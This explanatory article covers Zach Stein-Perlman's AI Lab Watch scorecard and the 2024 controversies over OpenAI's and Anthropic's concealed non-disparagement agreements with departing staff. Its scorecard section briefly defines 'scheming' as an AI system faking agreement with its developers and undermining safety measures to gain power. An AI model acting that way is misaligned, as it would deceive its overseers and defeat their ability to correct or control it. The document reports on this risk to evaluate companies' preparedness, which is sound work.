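# Zach Stein-Perlman on AI company integrity incidents and non-disparagement agreements

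## AI Lab Watch and its page on companies' integrity

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website about what the leading AI companies were doing for safety, from April 2024 to September 2025. He worried that powerful future AI systems could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Most of the site dealt with subjects like testing and security, but he also kept a record of what he called integrity incidents, in which a company appeared to have lied, misled people, broken a promise or discouraged criticism. Several concern contracts that stopped former staff of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) from criticising the company they had left.

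Stein-Perlman gives his field as AI strategy and governance. He posted much of his work on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk. LessWrong's *Frontier AI Companies*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the launch of AI Lab Watch to 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", though Michael Keenan had done most of the web development. He had collected actions that companies could take to reduce AI risk and evaluated the companies against them.

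The site's intended audience was less clear. A reader asked whether Stein-Perlman meant to put public pressure on the companies or to help AI safety people keep track of them. He answered that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier he was not on track to get it and was launching largely for feedback on whether to continue. Another reader wanted a simpler version that people would share widely. Stein-Perlman thought that would take a lot of work and expected someone else to make one soon. The site therefore mostly suited people who already followed the subject and were willing to click through criteria.

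In September 2025 Stein-Perlman put a notice on the home page saying that he no longer maintained the site but might return or hand it to someone else. His newsletter stopped the same month. The last issues listed in Reletter's directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*, are a survey of companies' policy advocacy and an attack on a safety policy from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The contract terms

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. It covers true criticism as well as false, so it restricts much more than defamation law does. In a non-disclosure agreement, the signer promises to keep certain facts secret, typically technical or commercial ones. If those facts include the existence of a non-disparagement agreement, the signer may not criticise the company or explain why they are keeping quiet, and outsiders cannot tell whether a silent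 former employee has no complaints or has signed something. In a mutual non-disparagement agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee.

Companies usually offer something in return for a signature, such as severance. Severance is money or benefits beyond what the company already owes a departing employee, so an employee who dislikes the conditions can turn it down and be no worse off than before the offer.

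Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over months or years in the job. In a reply to Stein-Perlman in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, the commenter Dagon described vested grants as "fully earned and delivered to the employee". A company that threatens to take them back is threatening to take pay for work already done.

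A company can apply the same pressure less visibly by controlling who may sell shares. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so an employee with a large holding may have no easy way to turn it into cash. The main chance is a tender offer, an organised occasion on which holders may sell. If the company decides who can take part, it can exclude a former employee and make their equity close to worthless to them for years without cancelling it. A promise never to cancel vested equity therefore does not rule out this pressure. Stein-Perlman called such exclusion a trick, and he noted with approval that a group of US senators had known to ask OpenAI about it.

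### The scorecard, and what it left out

The centre of AI Lab Watch was a scorecard of seven companies. On the last version Anthropic had 28%, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) 20% and OpenAI 18%. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 5% or less. Each figure was a weighted average over seven categories. The version that AI Lab Watch (2025) carried in July, with totals within a point of the last ones, shows how the numbers came about:

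| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
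| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Risk assessment meant testing whether a model had dangerous capabilities, or how close it was to having them. Stein-Perlman used "scheming" to describe an AI system faking agreement with its developers' aims and undermining safety measures to gain power. He wanted companies to be ready to catch such systems, above all when using them internally. For research, he gave companies credit for publishing safety work and helping outside researchers. Misuse prevention meant stopping customers from using a model to do catastrophic harm. Extreme security meant protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and code even from the most capable state hackers. The planning category covered whether a company had thought about what it would do if dangerous capabilities came soon and safety turned out to be hard.

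Anthropic led mostly because it did fairly well at testing and publishing. Risk assessment brought it about 12 points (27% of 44) and research about 9.5, together about 21 of its 27 points. No company had done much about scheming and extreme security, the problems Stein-Perlman considered hardest. Together these carried a third of the weight, and no company scored above 8% on them.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page of AI Lab Watch, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and he called the weights and many of the scores judgment calls. The weights reflected both how much a criterion mattered for safety and how much it could reveal about a company. The second consideration limited what he could score. When a reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* remarked that Google probably had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, Stein-Perlman agreed, but said he could not find objective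 criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference.

None of the scorecard's seven categories measured honesty. The closest was sharing information, which had a weight of 8% and covered whether a company told the public about incidents, risks and capabilities. A company can publish a great deal and still mislead people on one important point. The incidents on the integrity page did not affect the score either. Stein-Perlman kept that page under the heading "Resources" with several other reference pages. In May 2024, before he added it, he wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, a post about one of the other pages, that this part of the site was not connected to the scorecard. Anthropic could therefore come first on the scorecard while the integrity page had a section on its non-disparagement agreements.

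Others have continued to grade the companies since he stopped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which comes somewhat closer to covering integrity. Its six domains include "governance and accountability" and "information sharing and public messaging", and its survey included 16 questions for companies about their whistleblowing policies. The order at the top has hardly changed. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

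### The integrity page

Stein-Perlman prepared the integrity page partly in public. In a short LessWrong post, he wrote that he was working on "lab integrity issues", opened a draft for comments and asked what he was missing. He had planned to publish on a Monday morning, but then added that he would probably wait in case Anthropic clarified its position on non-disparagement. Waiting was fair to a company he was about to criticise, and it suggests that he cared more about accuracy than about publishing quickly.

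AI Lab Watch's page on integrity incidents at the frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) appeared on 10 July 2024, with separate sections for different companies. In a short announcement, *New page*, Stein-Perlman wrote that a companion page on the companies' policy advocacy had gone up a month before, and he invited suggestions for both. One reader proposed an addition to the Anthropic section on non-disparagement, and another was pleasantly surprised at how short the Google DeepMind section was.

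The second reader asked how much to conclude from that. DeepMind might have behaved better, but Stein-Perlman might also have lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about the companies there, or might not have looked very hard at DeepMind. His reply is the best guide to how he meant people to use the page.

Stein-Perlman said he had wanted to include analysis and compare the companies, but gave up. He had little confidence in his high-level judgments, and even less in those he could justify in a way others could follow. He also thought the page was impossible to summarise well, and that readers could easily read too much into a section's length.

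This standard is more demanding than the one he used for the scorecard, where he published percentages while calling them judgment calls. The difference is defensible. For the scorecard, he started from a list of desirable actions and asked the same questions of every company, so a company that did nothing got a zero. The integrity page had no such list. It recorded incidents that somebody had noticed, and there was no figure for how often a company could have misled people but didn't. He left out a comparison between companies, but the page's sections differed in length, and within three comments on LessWrong somebody was comparing them.

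### What a short section is worth

Stein-Perlman said readers should infer a little from how short DeepMind's section is, with some caveats. One was that he lived in the Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, so he was more likely to hear stories about the American companies.

His circle was also especially well informed about Anthropic. In *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company, Stein-Perlman said that he had picked Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen to him, and that he had sent most of the list to an employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, two weeks before publishing it. Someone with such contacts will hear of more incidents at Anthropic than at a company where he knows few people, even if the two companies behave identically.

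The remaining reason for caution is that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more in public and made more commitments, which Stein-Perlman considered a good thing, and so had more opportunities to be caught out. Suppose a talkative company makes forty promises that outsiders can check and breaks two, while a quiet company makes two and breaks one. If outsiders notice every breach, the talkative company will have two recorded incidents and the quiet company one. Ranking them by the length of their entries would make the quiet company look better, although it broke its promises at ten times the rate.

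A ranking of that kind would also have worked against his own advice. In the post on commitments, AI Lab Watch urged companies that had decided on a good action to announce it as well as take it, partly because announcing it makes them more likely to follow through. A public commitment also gives critics something to hold a company to, and if critics then ranked companies by their number of incidents, the safest course for a company would be to make no commitments.

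xAI was his example of a company with nothing to hold it to. In July 2024 Stein-Perlman knew of no integrity incidents there, leaving aside Musk's personal conduct, and he put this down to the company never talking about safety. Readers, he wrote, should not infer that xAI was "virtuous or trustworthy". In terms of the made-up example, xAI had made roughly zero promises, and a record of zero broken promises out of zero is no evidence either way.

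Later events support him. In early 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy, which Stein-Perlman at first grouped with other new company policies he called vague and weak. A commenter, Dan H, objected that xAI's thresholds for dangerous capabilities were concrete. Stein-Perlman mostly agreed and apologised for being sloppy, though he still doubted that the company's safeguards would hold up against determined users. When xAI published the final policy later that year, he called it "dreadful" in a newsletter headline listed on Reletter. Neither episode is an integrity incident, because publishing a bad policy isn't lying. But once xAI had published a policy, outsiders could compare its conduct with what it had written, which they couldn't do in July 2024.

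DeepMind is a harder case than xAI. Stein-Perlman gave it credit, "to some small but positive degree", for having mostly avoided, as far as he knew, being caught lying, breaking promises or being shady. The credit makes sense because DeepMind, unlike xAI, had made some statements about safety that it could have gone back on. It is small because DeepMind had said less than its rivals, and more loosely. In the July 2025 scorecard he gave it 13% for sharing information on risks, against 35% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI. When DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, in early 2025, he complained that it was "not very commitment-y". In the passages he picked out, the company says it intends to evaluate its models regularly and aims to share information with governments where appropriate. Promises worded this way are hard to break, so keeping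 them is weak evidence of the company's character.

In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic, Stein-Perlman pointed out a selection effect in what people post about, and suggested that someone correct for it by listing the ways Anthropic was better than its competitors. He added that negative posts get more upvotes, so readers see more of them. A person who followed these companies only through the forum would think worse of the much-discussed ones than the incidents justify.

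His word "caught" matters most for the contracts. Any outsider can find a broken public promise by comparing a document with what the company did, but they can't find a concealed non-disparagement agreement this way, because the people who know about it have promised not to mention it. While the agreement stays concealed, the company's record under that heading is as empty as if no agreement existed. The page could list Anthropic's agreements in July 2024 only because people had begun to talk about them by then.

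## OpenAI's departure agreements and the threat to vested equity

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's departure agreement (quoted in Willison 2024). It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

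### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units (PPUs), its substitute for shares, and many people received more in PPUs than in salary. In their joining paperwork, employees agreed to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their vested units. Unvested units went back to the company anyway. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given this requirement much thought. A general release is normally a waiver in which two sides give up legal claims against each other, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry.

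Employees saw the real release only when they quit. The long contract included a non-disparagement clause, a non-solicitation clause and a ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. Signers also had to keep the contract secret, which made it a concealed non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon after Piper's report, quotes the requirement to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and the clause making anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". This liability had no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have bankrupted its author.

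In exchange, employees kept their vested equity. Unlike someone who turns down severance, an employee who turned down this contract stood to lose years of pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", and Business Insider repeated the quote. Dagon, the LessWrong commenter who had described vested grants as fully earned, at first assumed that OpenAI must have been withholding something that had not vested. After seeing the documents, Dagon conceded the point and added that neither a past nor a current employer of theirs seemed able to withhold vested equity.

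The contract may not have been enforceable. One LessWrong reader pointed out that it made employees promise to sign "a" general release without telling them its terms. If OpenAI could fill in any terms it liked, employees kept their equity only at the company's discretion. If it couldn't, they could have met the requirement by signing a release that only waived their legal claims, and OpenAI had no right to demand that they also stay silent. But an employee would have had to risk millions of dollars to find out how a court would read the contract.

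OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the onboarding paperwork allowed sixty. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Another former employee declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Employees could sell PPUs only at tender offers that OpenAI ran. The new threat was probably easier to defend legally, because the founding documents of the entity that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell.

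### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign the departure agreement. In a LessWrong thread, *simeon_c's Shortform*, a reader who was considering raising money to compensate him asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo said the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that they were doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

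He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, was a bit scared of media attention, and wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it. Most people in his position would have signed, because the money was definite and the freedom to speak would matter only if they later had a criticism they badly wanted to make.

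Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the ability of OpenAI's leadership to handle AGI (AI that can do anything a human can) responsibly. In June 2024 he helped organise a group of current and former employees who publicly criticised the company, including for its restrictive exit agreements. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the group's letter as a call to give employees some way to act if an AI company was endangering safety.

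### Altman's apology and the leaked documents

When Piper's article came out, Stein-Perlman was already updating a LessWrong post about the resignations of two senior OpenAI researchers, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. The two had led Superalignment, the company's programme on controlling AI much smarter than people. He added Piper's findings to the post, then her news that OpenAI would no longer take equity from people who refused to sign. People who had already signed were still bound for life. Stein-Perlman called the change "slightly good", but thought OpenAI should release all of them from their agreements.

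The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised for it, and said he had not known about it. He invited anyone worried about an old agreement to contact him.

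Stein-Perlman objected that Altman had denied only that OpenAI took people's equity, whereas the issue for its integrity was whether it had threatened to. He also thought that whether former staff were allowed to sell their PPUs mattered more than whether they owned them. Altman's claim of ignorance surprised him, because he thought Altman must have known that departing staff were signing non-disparagement agreements they would rather not have signed. He suggested, charitably, that Altman might have been talking narrowly about "vested equity" and, given how odd PPUs were, saying something technically true.

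On 22 May Piper published a second article, this time with the documents. Altman had signed the founding papers of the equity company on 10 April 2023. Under their terms, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within sixty days, and OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement.

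The documents therefore show that Altman approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he knew how staff were using it. Stein-Perlman wrote that Altman may not have read every document he signed, but that this one seemed "quite important". He thought the signature was in tension with Altman's statement, but he did not call the statement a lie.

Stein-Perlman was firmer about the statement "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", which he called misleading because OpenAI had apparently made a regular practice of threatening departing employees with losing their vested equity or being unable to sell it. The statement may well be literally true, but it is little evidence of how the company behaved. If nearly everyone gives in to a threat, the company rarely has to carry it out, so we would expect to see no cancellations if the pressure was working.

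Executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on the day the documents came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the equity provision dated from 2019 and said the team had caught it about a month earlier.

### The release and its wording

OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement" to release them from their non-disparagement obligations. Stein-Perlman called this "great news" but noted that a substantial number of people might have signed something technically non-standard and so not be covered. He hoped to hear soon from people who had been released.

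OpenAI's fuller statement said it would drop the clauses from its standard paperwork and release former staff "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported the release of "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI employees who now led Anthropic. These were some of the former insiders whose opinions of the company mattered most.

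On 23 May OpenAI sent former staff a message, seen by Bloomberg, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. The promise therefore also covered people in Kokotajlo's position. Readers of Stein-Perlman's thread quickly pointed out that OpenAI had promised nothing about tender offers or about a clause that let it buy units back at a "fair market value". One reader wondered whether such an announcement was legally binding, and another thought the announcement alone had made the release effective.

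### Who was free to speak

The secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had kept its word. One participant in the thread argued that several former employees would probably criticise OpenAI if they could, so if most of them did not soon announce that they were free to do so, OpenAI had misled people.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* turned this into a public list. It was modeled on the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If the company receives one, it removes the statement, and readers can infer why. The LessWrong post asked former OpenAI staff who were free of the terms to say so. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them, people will start to wonder whether Alice, another former employee who has said nothing, is still bound.

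Based on the list, more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported being released when the post appeared. How alarming this is depends on what share of released people announce it. If OpenAI had released all 500 and one in a hundred had said so publicly, there would also have been five reports.

Piper joined the discussion and argued that the release was real. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. Most recipients hadn't commented in public. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but could be released by writing to OpenAI's HR department. Her evidence is better than the list's, since people could talk to her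 anonymously and she could compare what some of them told her before and after the release.

In its emails, OpenAI released one person who had worked there in 2017 from non-disparagement but not from keeping the agreement secret. They could now criticise the company but could not explain that they had previously been unable to. They wrote to HR, got permission and told the story in the comments. A former employee who had since worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an email from one side unclear. Some former staff had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. Cullen O'Keefe was one of them, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

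It is harder to tell how much criticism the contracts prevented. The commenter from METR had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed and could not recall worrying about the financial penalties. They thought other things held critics back more, such as ordinary confidentiality, fear that a company would be less willing to collaborate, and a wish to look like neutral experts. Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements until recently and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, called the company's conduct "highly inappropriate" but doubted that it had much effect on former staff who now evaluated AI models or worked on policy, because their jobs rarely involved disparaging companies.

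A reply to Hilton pointed out that outsiders could not check this, which is a good reason to object to the secrecy even if Hilton was right about most of the people.

### The senators' question about tender offers

In summer 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns in public, such as its power to exclude people from tender offers, where they could sell their equity. In its reply, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, but it didn't answer the question about tender offers.

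OpenAI had been vague on this before. When Vox asked about tender offers in May, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not promise that the practice would continue, or say whether it applied regardless of whether someone had signed an agreement or criticised OpenAI.

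The reply puzzled Stein-Perlman. He thought even a totally ruthless OpenAI would have no reason to exclude critics from a sale, because doing so would look terrible after Altman's "full stop". In his view, the company would therefore benefit from ruling it out, since staying vague kept former employees a little more afraid but also looked bad to the senators and to people like him.

OpenAI may have replied this way for several reasons. Lawyers often advise companies not to give up a power they might want later, and whoever drafted the reply may have reused an approved sentence without thinking about the difference. Or OpenAI may have valued keeping former staff slightly afraid more than Stein-Perlman supposed. The reply fits any of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of bad intent. It does show that OpenAI was directly invited to give up its remaining hold over former staff and didn't.

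### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had sent a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, complaining about OpenAI's agreements. The article's most serious allegation was that OpenAI had threatened employees with criminal prosecution if they reported legal violations to federal authorities. Stein-Perlman thought this was much more obviously bad than the concealed non-disparagement agreements, and that if the allegation was not exaggerated it "crosses previously-uncrossed integrity lines".

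Commenters on his post were less sure. One said that the SEC treats a secrecy agreement as an attempt to stop whistleblowers unless the agreement explicitly allows the signer to tell the SEC anything. The agency then often collects a large fine and pays the whistleblowers a share. A finance company's lawyers would know to add the exception, but OpenAI might just have used an ordinary Silicon Valley contract without consulting such lawyers. In that case, the complaint was not strong evidence of anything sinister.

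Someone answered that leaving out an exception was minor, but threatening people with prosecution was major. The word "criminal" was odd, because breaking a contract is normally a civil matter, and a commenter who reread the letter found that the word did not appear there. It came from the newspaper's paraphrase of Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers. The letter's allegations were that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that they had to keep the agreements themselves secret, and that they had to waive the payments Congress had created for whistleblowers.

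The commenters' argument is good but not conclusive. Kohn had referred to trade secret laws, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime in the United States, so he may have had something real in mind. The commenters could not check because they did not have the contracts. Still, the complainants would presumably have put their most serious accusation in their own letter.

Stein-Perlman left his first reaction in place and added a note that the charge was "probably exaggerated". He still criticized OpenAI for the waiver of whistleblower payments, which he considered "quite bad" by itself. Insiders who report their employer may lose their careers, and the payments are meant to partly compensate for that risk. However, his evidence for this remaining charge was weak, because he relied on not having seen anyone dispute it.

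The correction affected how Stein-Perlman later used the episode. When OpenAI announced that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make "protected disclosures" and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, he welcomed the end of the clauses as a default. He was sceptical about the rest, given OpenAI's past attempts to discourage dissent. He listed the non-disparagement agreements among those attempts without qualification, but put "maybe" before the whistleblower complaint.

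### California's law

OpenAI's policy was a promise that the company could change, but a California law now covers part of the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, at the end of September 2025, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). It requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to use contracts that stop employees responsible for safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

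SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but does not give former staff a general right to criticise an AI company in public. A researcher who wanted to write that they had lost trust in the leadership, as Kokotajlo did, would still need to have left without signing a non-disparagement agreement.

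## Anthropic's concealed non-disparagement clauses

Former OpenAI employees who had left largely over safety founded Anthropic, which presented itself as the more careful company. Within two months of Piper's first article, LessWrong readers learned that Anthropic had also paid departing staff to keep quiet.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements. He said he was confident of this from private information he couldn't share. He said the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to sign. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

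Other readers had little evidence to check this against. A current Anthropic employee had just reread their contract and found no non-disparagement clause, but this was weak evidence because OpenAI's staff had seen theirs only when they quit. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered them such an agreement, so it evidently didn't ask everyone.

One commenter worried that Habryka's source might have broken a promise of secrecy, and wanted to preserve a norm against doing so. Habryka declined to say whether the source had. Another commenter replied that it mattered whether the company would have lifted the secrecy if asked, as Anthropic soon did.

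### McCandlish's two statements

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied in the thread. Both of his statements are on his LessWrong page, *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. His account was new and unverified, but Jack Clark, another cofounder, confirmed on Twitter that the first statement was the company's official position.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had come to think this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He added that the company regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear on this point".

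Habryka asked whether this last remark was "a straightforward lie". The agreements he knew of had very clearly barred the signer from mentioning the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, then confirmed that his own agreement was explicit about this and said he couldn't see how anyone would misread it. He also said he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known.

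In his second statement, McCandlish said Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He said anyone who had signed one was now free to talk about having done so, whatever the agreement said about secrecy. Habryka replied that this didn't answer his question and asked for a plain confirmation on the record.

Readers disagreed about how bad the word "unclear" was. One thought it was a normal thing for a spokesperson to say. Another offered to bet that a randomly chosen reader would take it to mean that the contracts were merely vague, but guessed that McCandlish was genuinely confused. He said only that "some" agreements were unclear, which could be literally true even if others were explicit, but it still gave a false impression of Nanda's agreement. Ignorance is a plausible excuse for his first statement but a worse one for his second, which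 he wrote after people had told him what the contracts said. Even then, he avoided saying directly that Anthropic had used such clauses.

Anthropic admitted that it had routinely used non-disparagement terms, conceded only indirectly that they were secret, and denied that they were linked to vested equity. Nobody in the thread produced evidence against the denial, and Habryka had never alleged such a link.

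Several questions remained. The commenter aysja asked whether Anthropic had given the agreements to all departing employees or only some, and how it chose. Habryka asked what fraction of past employees had received one, because McCandlish had described a default practice as "narrow cases". Another reader suggested that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss, which would make "narrow" more accurate. McCandlish was asked to confirm this, but the thread has no answer from him.

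Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce old agreements on subjects other than safety. If the clauses were bad enough to drop for future staff, he saw no reason to keep past staff under them. The limit to safety also meant that a former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would have had to guess whether the company would count that as a safety concern.

Someone else asked why Anthropic had said nothing in May, when the news about OpenAI broke. According to McCandlish, the company began changing its agreements two weeks after Piper's article, so it had noticed the problem by then. It fixed its templates without telling the public, and people who had already signed had no way of knowing that the company might release them.

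McCandlish also pointed to an anonymous internal line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy of adopting stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Employees could instead send them to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, handled them. One reader wanted a route to a director outside the family, and an Anthropic employee promised to suggest it. Former staff could also use the line, but their complaints would go only to Anthropic.

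### What Nanda had signed

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* gives the fullest account of an actual agreement. Nanda had worked at Anthropic for six months and received a cash payment for signing. He had no equity for the company to threaten. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes, and it would have paid for a different one if he had preferred. He didn't ask to remove the concealed non-disparagement clause. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered turning the money down.

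Nanda published the wording of the agreement, in which each side promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. The non-disparagement clause had exceptions for whistleblowing under British employment law and for reporting crimes or regulatory breaches. The whistleblowers who wrote to the SEC complained that OpenAI's agreements lacked an exception of this kind. But Nanda's is a single British agreement, and Anthropic's American ones may have been worded differently.

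After the thread began, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both clauses. He then said he had nothing very disparaging to say. He was broadly a fan of the company, had recommended that friends take safety jobs there and would seriously consider going back. His biggest criticism was that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and hadn't explained its reasons clearly in public.

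This is some evidence that the clause hadn't suppressed much in Nanda's case. It is weaker evidence about other people, because a former employee with harsher things to say might not want to ask the company's HR department for permission. Nanda didn't think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, at least two people had signed.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
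|---|---|---|
| What refusing could cost | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars | A severance payment the employee did not yet have |
| Who had to decide whether to sign | Departing staff in general | People offered severance; some contracts outside the US also had the terms |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal that the agreement existed | The same, in the agreement Nanda published |
| Release | The company wrote to most former staff, but excepted mutual agreements | The company publicly let everyone disclose their agreements, and released Nanda fully when he asked |

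What people stood to lose differed greatly between the companies. If we care mainly about how they treated their employees, Anthropic behaved much better.

On secrecy there is little to choose between them, and both companies misled outsiders in the same way.

OpenAI was better at releasing people from their agreements in one respect, since it contacted most of them without waiting for them to ask. Anthropic was better on mutual agreements, since it released Nanda from one while OpenAI left people who had them bound. McCandlish said Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements, but those obligations restrict what the company says about former employees.

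### The defence that such clauses are standard

A startup founder in the thread argued that people were reading too much into the clauses. The founder had received two templates for severance letters, one from a leading Silicon Valley investor and one from a leading law firm. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. So did the top three templates in a Google search. (The founder also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of startups had a similar non-disparagement clause. This adds little.)

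The founder defended the non-disparagement clause by saying that dismissed employees often don't fully know why they lost their jobs, and that a company that answers their complaints in public risks lawsuits or revealing private facts about colleagues. Confidentiality, the founder said, stops other employees from learning what someone received and demanding the same. The founder also argued that, unlike at OpenAI, anyone who would rather be free to criticise can turn down a few weeks' or months' pay.

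The clauses could have got into Anthropic's paperwork without anybody intending to silence critics. A LessWrong commenter called kave said that how they got there would affect how bad the episode was. In kave's view, it would be a somewhat bad oversight if a lawyer had included the clauses in a first draft and no employee had ever objected, but "quite bad" if Anthropic's leaders had asked for them or had insisted on keeping them when a departing employee wanted them out.

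But the founder's reasons don't justify the secrecy. A company can keep the size of a payment confidential and still let the recipient say they accepted money in return for not criticising it. Another commenter proposed roughly this, but would also have let former staff object years later if public information convinced them the company was doing the wrong thing. One participant called the secrecy "much more insidious" than non-disparagement alone.

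The template also matters more at Anthropic than at an ordinary startup, where the public usually loses very little when a former employee stays silent. Anthropic was building a technology that its own leaders considered potentially catastrophic, and former staff were among the few people outside the company who knew how it made decisions.

### Stein-Perlman's response

Stein-Perlman wrote in reply to McCandlish that if he were in charge of Anthropic, he "just wouldn't use non-disparagement". His position goes further than objecting to the secrecy, because it would rule out even an openly acknowledged agreement with someone the company had dismissed.

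McCandlish had ended his first statement by asking people to keep up the pressure on AI companies. Stein-Perlman responded with three requests unrelated to the contracts. He asked Anthropic to say whether its RSP had replaced an earlier policy on advancing the frontier of AI. He also asked it to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, and to promise to tell the public about major changes to it. Finally, he asked it to set up the bug bounty programme it had committed to a year earlier, which would pay outsiders for finding flaws in models. He said the bug bounty wasn't very important and that Anthropic was doing a good job in many areas.

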